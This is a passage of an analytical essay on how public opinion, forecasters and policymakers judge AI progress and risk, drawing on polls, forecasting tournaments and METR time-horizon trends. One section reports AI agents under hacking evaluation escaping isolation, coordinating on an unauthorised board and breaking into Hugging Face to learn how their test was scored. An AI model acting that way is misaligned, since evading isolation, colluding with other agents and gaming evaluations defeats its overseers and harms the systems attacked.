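People who see more of AI may even be less worried about it. In many of the 25 countries that Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed, people who are online almost constantly were less likely to be concerned than people who go online less often. In Greece, 20% of those online almost constantly were concerned, compared with 52% of those online less often. Constant internet users are usually younger, though, so age may explain part of this gap.

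### Young Americans and jobs

The American average stayed flat, but views among younger and older adults changed greatly in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55%, while the share among those aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. Changes this large are unlikely to be chance, even with the smaller sample in each age group.

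Pew also asked in 2024 and 2026 whether AI will lead to more or fewer U.S. jobs over the next 20 years. The answers are forecasts, so they help test whether concern follows expectations.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | More concerned, 2024 | More concerned, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | 56% | 47% |
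| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | 59% | 59% |

The more an age group's expectation of job losses grew, the more its concern grew. Ranking the four groups by either increase gives the same order, which would happen by chance only one time in 24. This is some of the better polling evidence for the trajectory account, since it links a change in expectations to a change in concern. But there are only four groups, and the link could run the other way. Young people who had come to dislike AI for other reasons might have become more ready to believe that it will destroy jobs.

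They might also have been responding to the present. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53% of Americans in a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI could put someone in their household out of work. The poll followed a series of AI-related job cuts, including a plan by the software company Intuit to lay off 17% of its workforce. But fear for jobs was already widespread in August 2025, when 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) shows that the fear extends beyond the United States, based on Pew's survey of 37 countries.

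Concern about jobs doesn't fit neatly into any of the three accounts, because it depends on whether people expect to be affected as well as on what they expect AI to do. A 22-year-old and a 60-year-old can expect the same AI in 2040, but only the 22-year-old expects to be working then. That may be why concern rose among the young and fell among people close to retirement, even though both groups became somewhat more likely to expect job losses.

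### Questions that did move

Other pollsters have repeated their questions, and some of their results changed more than Pew's. Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University (2026) found that attitudes toward AI improved for two years, then became more negative in 2026, especially among young adults. Quinnipiac found that negative views rose by 11 points in one year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked twice in 2026 about AI's impact on the country over the next ten years. Reuters and Ipsos have asked regularly since March 2026 about AI's impact on society today, most recently in Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

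| Poll | Negative answer | Share giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (May 2026) |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Annenberg | AI's impact over the next ten years will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI's impact on society today is negative | 34% (June 2026), 36% (August), 39% (September) |

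Gallup's results are harder to reconcile with the present-level account than Pew's plateau is. AI became much more capable between 2023 and 2025, but the share of people who thought it did more harm than good fell by nine percentage points. People may have found chatbots useful and harmless after using them for a while, as the British participants in the ChatGPT experiment did. Or the alarm of 2023 may have faded, as the event-and-cue account predicts.

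The increase after 2025 is harder to explain by events. Most of it had happened by March 2026 in Quinnipiac's polls and by May in Gallup's, before the summer's incidents with AI agents. In the same period, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from about two hours to about twelve. But Americans were also hearing about layoffs and data centres, and a new administration had embraced the AI industry, so the timing alone doesn't show that capability caused the increase.

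### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test, rather than to steal the answers. Reuters reports that neither company knew about the break-in at first.

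All three accounts predict that news of the break-in would increase worry. The break-in was dramatic, and it showed that hundreds of agents could cooperate in an attack without human direction, which most people had presumably not known. It could also have led people to expect more trouble from later systems. Only the event-and-cue account predicts that the worry would soon fade.

The polls show little sign of a large increase. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who saw AI's impact as negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. Reuters correctly called this a new high, but each poll had a margin of error of about 3 points, which makes the margin for the difference between them about 4. If opinion had not changed, two such polls would still differ by at least 3 points, in either direction, about one time in eight.

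The 5-point rise from 34% in June, before the break-in, is larger. Taken by itself, it is slightly more than chance would usually produce. However, June was the lowest reading and September the highest, and comparing the two extremes of a series exaggerates the change. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) gives another reading from 2026, of 35%. A real increase of a few points is plausible, but not a jump like the one in 2023.

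Quinnipiac's polls show no increase in the share of people who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which was 55% in March and 53% in late September. The question may be a bad measure of the reaction to the break-in, because people can be alarmed by what the agents did without expecting AI to harm their own daily lives. The Reuters/Ipsos question has a similar weakness. It is about AI's impact on society "today", and an attack on a company that most Americans have never heard of had little effect on society.

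The Reuters/Ipsos question also offers a middle answer, "mix of positive and negative". In June, 53% chose it and only 2% skipped the question, according to the questionnaire that Ipsos (2026) published. Reuters wrote that everyone who chose neither a positive nor a negative answer in September was unsure or gave no answer, but if the September question was the same, about half of Americans had a mixed opinion. Some of them could have become much more worried and still chosen the middle answer.

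### Separating the event from the warnings

Even if concern did rise between August and September, the break-in might not have caused the increase. In September, leaders of major AI companies called for slower development and more oversight, and 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed news of the call. In the same month, a researcher left the AI company Anthropic because he feared that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the company, put the chance of such a catastrophe within ten years at more than 10%.

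The timing slightly favours the warnings over the break-in as the explanation for the rise. The break-in happened in July and METR reported on it in August, but the Reuters/Ipsos figure rose by only 2 points from June to August. It rose by 3 more points in September, when the company leaders spoke out. However, both changes are within the margin of error, and people may have taken weeks to hear about the break-in.

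The break-in and the warnings may also both have shifted opinion. The break-in may have helped persuade company leaders to call for a slowdown, and the public may then have reacted to what they said. Someone who had never heard of Hugging Face could have learned from a chief executive that AI agents were escaping from tests. The incident would then have affected that person's opinion only because prominent people talked about it.

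A daily poll of a few hundred people would show whether answers changed when the break-in became public or when the leaders spoke. If concern also rises after incidents that leaders don't comment on, warnings can't be the whole explanation. Researchers could also run an experiment in which some participants read about the break-in, some read the leaders' warning and others read both, although by autumn 2026 many people would already have heard about the break-in and the warning.

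In September, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought that slowing AI development, as some in the industry had proposed, would be a good thing, and 13% thought it would be bad. People may find a warning more believable when it goes against the speaker's financial interest, or they may have already wanted a slowdown.

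### Human survival and the speed of AI

Several polls in September 2026 found widespread concern about extreme outcomes. In the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though some of them may think extinction very unlikely. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

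These fears were common well before the break-in. In Ipsos's August 2025 poll, 67% said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. The 61% who saw a threat to civilization in 2023, this 67% and Quinnipiac's 73% may not show a steady rise in fear, because the three questions differ. A person can expect uncontrollable consequences for the job market, for example, and never think about extinction.

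Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33% chose agents. If the break-in had dominated people's thinking, we might expect agents to come first. But without an earlier result to compare, we can't tell whether 33% is a large increase or a fall.

People's views on the speed of AI development seem more relevant to whether they follow the trend. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. In the poll, 64% said that AI in the United States was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

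The answer "too fast" combines an estimate of how quickly AI is developing with a view of how quickly it should. Someone who knows METR's doubling time could answer "about right" because they look forward to the results. Someone who has no idea how fast AI is improving could answer "too fast" because chatbots keep appearing in apps they use, or because a company wants to build a data centre nearby. That second answer would be a reaction to how quickly companies are spreading AI rather than to how capable it is becoming.

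The party split suggests that general attitudes matter a good deal. Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans. The two parties more likely differ in how they feel about AI companies, or about the government that is supposed to supervise them, than in how closely they have followed AI's progress.

In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI was developing faster than people had expected. This is a better measure of attention to the trend, because it is about a forecast rather than a preference. A slight majority said "faster", as we would expect if people look ahead but underestimate exponential growth. Still, respondents may not have had any expectation until a pollster asked. A pollster could improve on both questions by asking people what they think AI will be able to do in two years, and asking again two years later.

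Some people judge AI by where they think it is going. The Associated Press spoke to a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern was job losses, including his own. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), he pictures self-driving trucks running on the motorway around the clock and mentions the film *Terminator*. His concern is about the future, but it seems to rest on a vivid picture of one outcome rather than on a growth rate. If many people think as he does, they could remain equally worried whether AI's time horizons doubled every four months or every twelve.

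### Party, data centres and trust

The clearest evidence for cues comes from differences between Republicans and Democrats. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that in 2021 and 2023, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI was about 15 points higher among Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the parties were level by June 2025, at 50% and 51%. A year later, Roser notes, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned. The gap had thus shifted by about 22 points in three years.

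Democrats became more concerned about AI while Republicans became less so, which is another reason the national average stayed flat. Both have access to the same AI systems and could read about the same incidents, so the parties should have moved in the same direction if concern depended only on what AI can do or how fast it is improving.

The Washington Times (2026) reports that Donald Trump's second administration has favoured deregulation and national competitiveness in AI and reversed earlier federal oversight. It also cites a survey of corporate reputations in which the two parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but Democrats had almost no favourable views of them two years later. Partisans may be adopting the positions of leaders they like and rejecting those of leaders they dislike. By September 2026 the parties also differed widely on how serious the risks were. In YouGov's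 *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

Party affiliation can't explain the 2023 jump in concern, however. Pew found that Republicans were more concerned than Democrats by about the same margin before and after it, so concern must have risen by similar amounts in both parties. Cues from politicians seem to have divided a public that was already worried for some other reason.

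Data centres give people a reason to dislike AI that has little to do with its abilities. In the June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 45% opposed building new ones in the United States, 16% were in favour and 36% chose a neutral answer. Opposition rose to 59% for a site within 10 miles of the respondent's home, and 76% said that being concerned about the environmental impact described their views at least somewhat well. In October, about two-thirds opposed new data centres, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Opposition may not have grown, because a question without a neutral answer would push many of the people who chose one in June to take a side.

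In that October poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). Some of the 57% may have been thinking of data centres' effect on electricity bills. But in June a quarter of Americans had heard nothing about the data centre debate, so it can't explain everyone's opinion.

Distrust is a broader explanation. Ipsos argues that Americans are negative about AI partly because many believe the economy is rigged for the rich and powerful, and see AI as part of that. This could explain why Americans are gloomier than people in most other countries, but it would explain the 2023 jump in concern only if trust collapsed in the same few months.

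Trust in government may explain more of what has happened since. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in a February 2026 survey that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. People who think a technology is dangerous will worry more if they also think nobody competent is in charge of it. If this drives the party gap, the gap should reverse when a Democrat next becomes president, however capable AI is by then.

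## How researchers, engineers and forecasters judge AI progress

Many researchers and forecasters know the trend in AI progress, so their views can show how people judge AI once they know it. Opinion polls can't show this, because most respondents have probably never seen a chart of AI progress. Some researchers and forecasters have put dates and probabilities on what they expect, and they have often expected slower progress than the trend implied. Some groups that expect fast progress are worried about it, and others are hopeful.

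### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They included experts on subjects such as AI, climate change or nuclear war, and superforecasters, who have a record of highly accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

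| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A good forecaster who answers many questions will see some unlikely things happen, so one surprise would prove little, but four are harder to excuse. The chance of all four outcomes can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so superforecasters' forecasts implied at most a 2.3% chance of the combined result, and experts' forecasts at most 8.6%. Multiplying the four probabilities together would be wrong, because fast progress in AI makes all the outcomes more likely at once.

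Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to be a field that progressed quickly. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

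Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that both rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Something that grows by 2% a year is only 6% larger after three years, so a forecast of no change is nearly right. The two rules give very different answers for quantities that grow much faster, as AI's time horizons do, so the success of the no-change rule on these questions is no reason to use it for AI.

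Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. So when skilled people departed from the trend, their reasons did not make them more accurate on average. The forecasts covered bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so this result is only moderate evidence about AI.

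### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A later group of forecasters did better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025, which AI Digest had collected in a survey. The respondents had found the survey mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Half of the survey was about benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI. OpenAI's o3 model raised some of the best benchmark scores around the time people were answering.

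| Benchmark | Best score at the time (after o3) | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

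The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, somewhat too high on one and too low on the other two. The largest error was on Cybench. Epoch AI guesses from the few dozen explanations forecasters gave that some had not extended the existing trend and had reasoned only that the test was hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

These forecasts had several advantages over those in the 2022 tournament. They looked one year ahead instead of three, and the table shows the crowd's median, which is usually more accurate than individual forecasts. The forecasters also followed AI closely. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in it, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

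If progress is fast, people who expect fast progress will look skilled, whatever their method. Epoch AI's results are somewhat reassuring on this point, because respondents who expected such machines before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but were no more accurate.

### When will AI manage an eight-hour task?

The best evidence on how forecasters change their minds comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, respondents predicted how large AI's impact would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

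| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Between the two surveys, the best measured time horizon rose from a few hours to about twelve. The experts' small change fits the trajectory account if they had expected this rise. Superforecasters started lower and moved about halfway towards the experts, as we would expect if the progress had surprised them more. The public's forecasts hardly changed, perhaps because people didn't notice the progress or thought it irrelevant to 2040. The averages also hide larger changes in both directions, with 15% of participants raising their forecast by more than a whole level and 11% lowering it by that much.

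LEAP's 2026 survey is also the source of the experts' 2030 date and the public's 2037 date for AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks. The median superforecaster said 2028. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The trend gives its own date in two steps:

doublings needed = log₂(8 / 1.5) ≈ 2.4

time needed = 2.4 × 7 months ≈ 17 months

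That gives a date of September 2027. With METR's shorter doubling times of 131 and 89 days, the dates would be March 2027 and November 2026. All three groups expected it later.

The same groups' forecasts of the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 were close to the trend, which is some evidence against the obvious explanation, exponential growth bias. The other figures in this table follow from the groups' answers, with the middle of each forecast year as the date.

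| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Doubling time this implies for 2026 | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| Median date for eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Doubling time this implies after 2026 | 34 months | 15 months | 89 months |
| Date for eight hours if growth were a straight line | September 2028 | July 2028 | April 2029 |

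As the last row shows, even a forecaster who ignored compounding would predict eight-hour tasks in 2028 or 2029. The superforecasters' date fits this straight line, but the experts' and the public's dates are later. Exponential growth bias can't explain a forecast that is slower than a straight line. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or doubted that METR would be able to measure such long tasks. Or people may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

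The near-term forecasts soon looked too cautious as well. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was already within the range that experts and superforecasters had predicted for the end of the year. If the time horizon doubles every seven months from there, it will reach eight hours in February 2027.

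The experts' dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) were much later. LEAP defined AGI as AI that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happens. That is twenty years after the experts' date for eight-hour software tasks, which implies that they think METR's tasks are far from a whole job. However, the experts were forecasting what a panel will agree on, and forecasts of opinion are easy to misread. According to an exchange under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics found an error of this kind in how it had framed an earlier question.

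### Did ChatGPT change researchers' minds?

AI researchers brought their forecasts forward sharply after ChatGPT came out. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. In late 2023, the respondents' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. The date had been 2060 in a similar survey in summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and 2061 in 2016.

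The date thus moved by only one year over six years, then by thirteen years over the next year. METR's trend line has no jump in 2023, so anyone following it would have had little reason to change their forecast so much. Researchers, like the public, seem to have reacted to what they saw AI do, or to the excitement around it. But the trajectory account can also explain the change if researchers had expected slower progress, as the forecasts in the 2022 tournament suggest many experts had.

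The forecast dates vary a lot with the wording of the question. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 when machines would be able to do all human work, the answer was 2047 if the question was about every task and 2116 if it was about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart, about five times the change in forecasts that followed ChatGPT.

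Researchers' estimates of the danger did not change when they began to expect advanced AI sooner. In both 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that it would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. This counts somewhat against the view that people judge AI risk by where capability is heading, though a person can expect AI to arrive earlier and still think it will be just as dangerous.

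People who study METR's measurements seem to change their minds differently. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) compared the year's progress with an earlier argument that it might be very fast, with time horizons reaching eight hours by then. The doubling time in 2025 had been about 135 days, faster than in 2024, but there had been no very large jump. An impressive new model could therefore count as evidence against the fastest forecasts. By contrast, after Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra raised her guess for the time horizon at the end of 2026 from 24 hours to more than 100.

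Both people reacted to how far the new model was from the forecast, as the trajectory account predicts. But they write about AI trends for a living, and most researchers may well react more as the surveys suggest.

### Engineers who use AI every day

Engineers who build software with AI see what the tools can do every working day, but they may not know how fast the tools are improving or have thought much about catastrophes. There is little direct evidence on how they judge AI's risks. The closest group here is Epoch AI's sample, which included many people early in their AI careers. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, well above the median among published researchers. But people who subscribe to a newsletter about where AI is heading and answer its survey are probably more worried than the average engineer.

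There is better evidence on whether engineers judge present AI correctly. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

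These tools are long out of date, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much AI helps programmers now. It is more useful as evidence about perception, because the programmers had used AI for hours and still got the direction of the effect wrong. They overrated AI's usefulness, whereas people who see an AI make a silly mistake tend to underrate its ability. Usefulness and ability are different, though, because an AI can write an impressive program that takes longer to check and correct than a person would have taken to write it. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR researchers were also exploring transcripts of coding agents as a way to estimate time savings without relying on programmers' impressions.

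If engineers can misjudge what AI does for them today, people who judge risk by present capability may not get good evidence from using it daily. Becker and colleagues did not study how such mistakes affect people's worry about AI, so the effect remains unknown.

### Will the growth level off?

Ignoring the trend is only a mistake if the trend continues. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that AI might be on an S-curve, which looks exponential at first but then slows and flattens. They took METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and fitted

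h = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

where h is the time horizon, d is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it rises. Growth in hours is fastest at the inflection point, where h has reached half the ceiling. Their best fit put that point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. Leading models then had time horizons of a little under two hours, so the fitted ceiling must have been between three and four.

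The result depends on how one measures the fit. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the time horizon itself, while METR fits its logarithm. If a curve is 10% off for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, whose time horizon was about 173 minutes, the error is 17 minutes, or about 300 when squared. If the curve is ten times too high for GPT-2, whose time horizon was two seconds, the error is 0.3 minutes, or 0.09 when squared. The S-curve therefore follows the last few models closely, and the first few years barely affect it. METR's method gives equal weight to errors of the same ratio, which seems fairer when the question is whether time horizons keep multiplying. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't strictly comparable, and say they want to show that a plateau is plausible, not certain.

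Ge and colleagues' second argument is harder to dismiss. They model capability as two factors multiplied together, the basic language model and the later training that teaches it to reason step by step. Each factor follows its own S-curve. They estimate the first curve's inflection point at November 2024 and the second's at June 2026. They prove that several such curves multiplied together can grow roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. A long exponential trend may therefore come from a series of inventions whose gains each level off, and it may continue only as long as new ones arrive.

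The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) replied that on the day the paper appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that kept to the trend, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". This is a fair criticism of the single S-curve. METR had by then revised its measurements upwards, which would raise the fitted ceiling to perhaps five or six hours, but Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, reached about twice that. The lower end of the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, was close to the ceiling, but the Mythos preview later did better still.

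The argument about two technologies could only be tested after July 2026, because its forecast hardly differs from METR's until then. It predicted a plateau after that date, but there is no sign of one. Newsroom America reports that the November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Ge and colleagues could reply that another breakthrough has arrived, which their theory allows. But if another S-curve can always be added, the theory gives little guidance about when growth will stop.

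Others expect progress to slow because resources are limited. *METR time horizons*, an article from early 2026, argued that the faster recent pace would probably end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, took up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. Companies can quickly multiply the computing power they use for reinforcement learning while its share is small, but once the share is large, that use can grow only about as fast as their total computing power. It is too early to reject this argument.

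A separate measure supports steady progress so far. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The method assumes nothing about how capability changes over time, but the best models still improved in a nearly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. Each extra unit multiplies the time horizon by about 40, so this linear growth in capability corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, which doubles roughly every four months. Extending the line to October 2028 gives a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

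Growth may even be speeding up because AI now helps to develop AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November 2026 assessment of this effect at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

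That forecast extrapolates a change in the growth rate, and the change is much less certain than the growth rate itself. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

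### From test tasks to ordinary work

A trend can continue on test tasks and still be a poor guide to how AI performs elsewhere. Naam compares estimated time horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI handles their employees' real work. For September 2026, the estimated time horizon at 80% success was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's chart would predict.

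Naam converted the 26.7 hours from an index of benchmark scores that uses Ho and colleagues' method, so it is not a METR measurement. Small errors in such an index become large errors in hours. In Ho and colleagues' version, an error of 0.2 units, about the distance between the best model and the tenth best, changes the time horizon by a factor of two. But a factor of two is far too little to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

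Impossible tasks could explain much more of it, an objection that Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of the jobs that employees give an AI are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, no AI can reach 80% success, however capable it is. The internal figure would then be low partly because of the jobs. METR's tasks have the opposite bias, since each needs a clear result that METR can score. AI's ability to do ordinary work probably lies between the two figures, and the range is wide enough for people who accept the same benchmark results to disagree completely about what AI can do.

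METR's longest measurements are weaker because they rely mostly on estimates of how long tasks take people. In its January 2026 set, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias even the doubling time. Their faster times would make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and so understate how fast AI is improving.

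### From capability to danger

Risk can change at a different rate from capability, even when the capability trend is reliable. It can grow much faster when an attack has many steps. Suppose 50 steps in a row have to succeed. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack 0.5% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 61% of the time. But risk could fall as AI improves if defenders use the same AI to find and repair weaknesses first.

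People who forecast the near future accurately don't agree about the danger either. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions about the first few years and their estimates of long-term risks, up to 2100, were all close to zero. This suggests that skill at short-term forecasting doesn't by itself lead people to a particular view of catastrophe, though it doesn't settle whose fears are justified.

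In LEAP, the groups that expected eight-hour tasks sooner were also more hopeful. About 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts thought AI would have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Epoch AI's forecasters also expected fast progress, yet most of them saw a substantial chance of disaster. A person can think AI will probably do a lot of good and still give a 10% chance of catastrophe. But the contrast is hard to explain if people judge risk by where capability is heading and their worry simply rises with the capability they expect.

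Researchers can separate beliefs about speed from beliefs about consequences by asking the same people to imagine both slow and rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* did this for benefits in June and July 2026. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The difference measures how much experts think AI capability affects these deaths, whatever speed of progress they expect. Asking the same questions about catastrophes would show how strongly their worry depends on capability.

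Epoch AI's review shows that the consequences of AI progress are much harder to forecast than benchmark scores. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025, and it did. A high rating meant, among other things, that a model could meaningfully help someone with basic training to create such a threat. Forecasters also expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. It grew almost fivefold, while many had assumed it would double or triple as before.

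By contrast, the forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. The median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, up from about 0.4%, but only about 0.6% did. Some of those who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and growing concern about AI safety to sharply increase public attention.

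## What moves policymakers

Governments can know more about AI's progress than the public does, because some employ experts who test new systems. But politicians also hear from voters, AI companies and campaigners. Researchers have rarely asked politicians how dangerous they think AI is, and most of the evidence about what changes their minds is anecdotal, drawn from the reasons they give in public.

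### What surveys of officials measure

One survey covered 524 local elected officials in the United States in April and May 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in May and June 2023, after it. Between the two rounds, Republican officials moved towards majority support for regulating AI, which Democrats favoured more strongly in both years. ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute's open letter and months of news coverage all came between the rounds, so any or all of them could explain the change.

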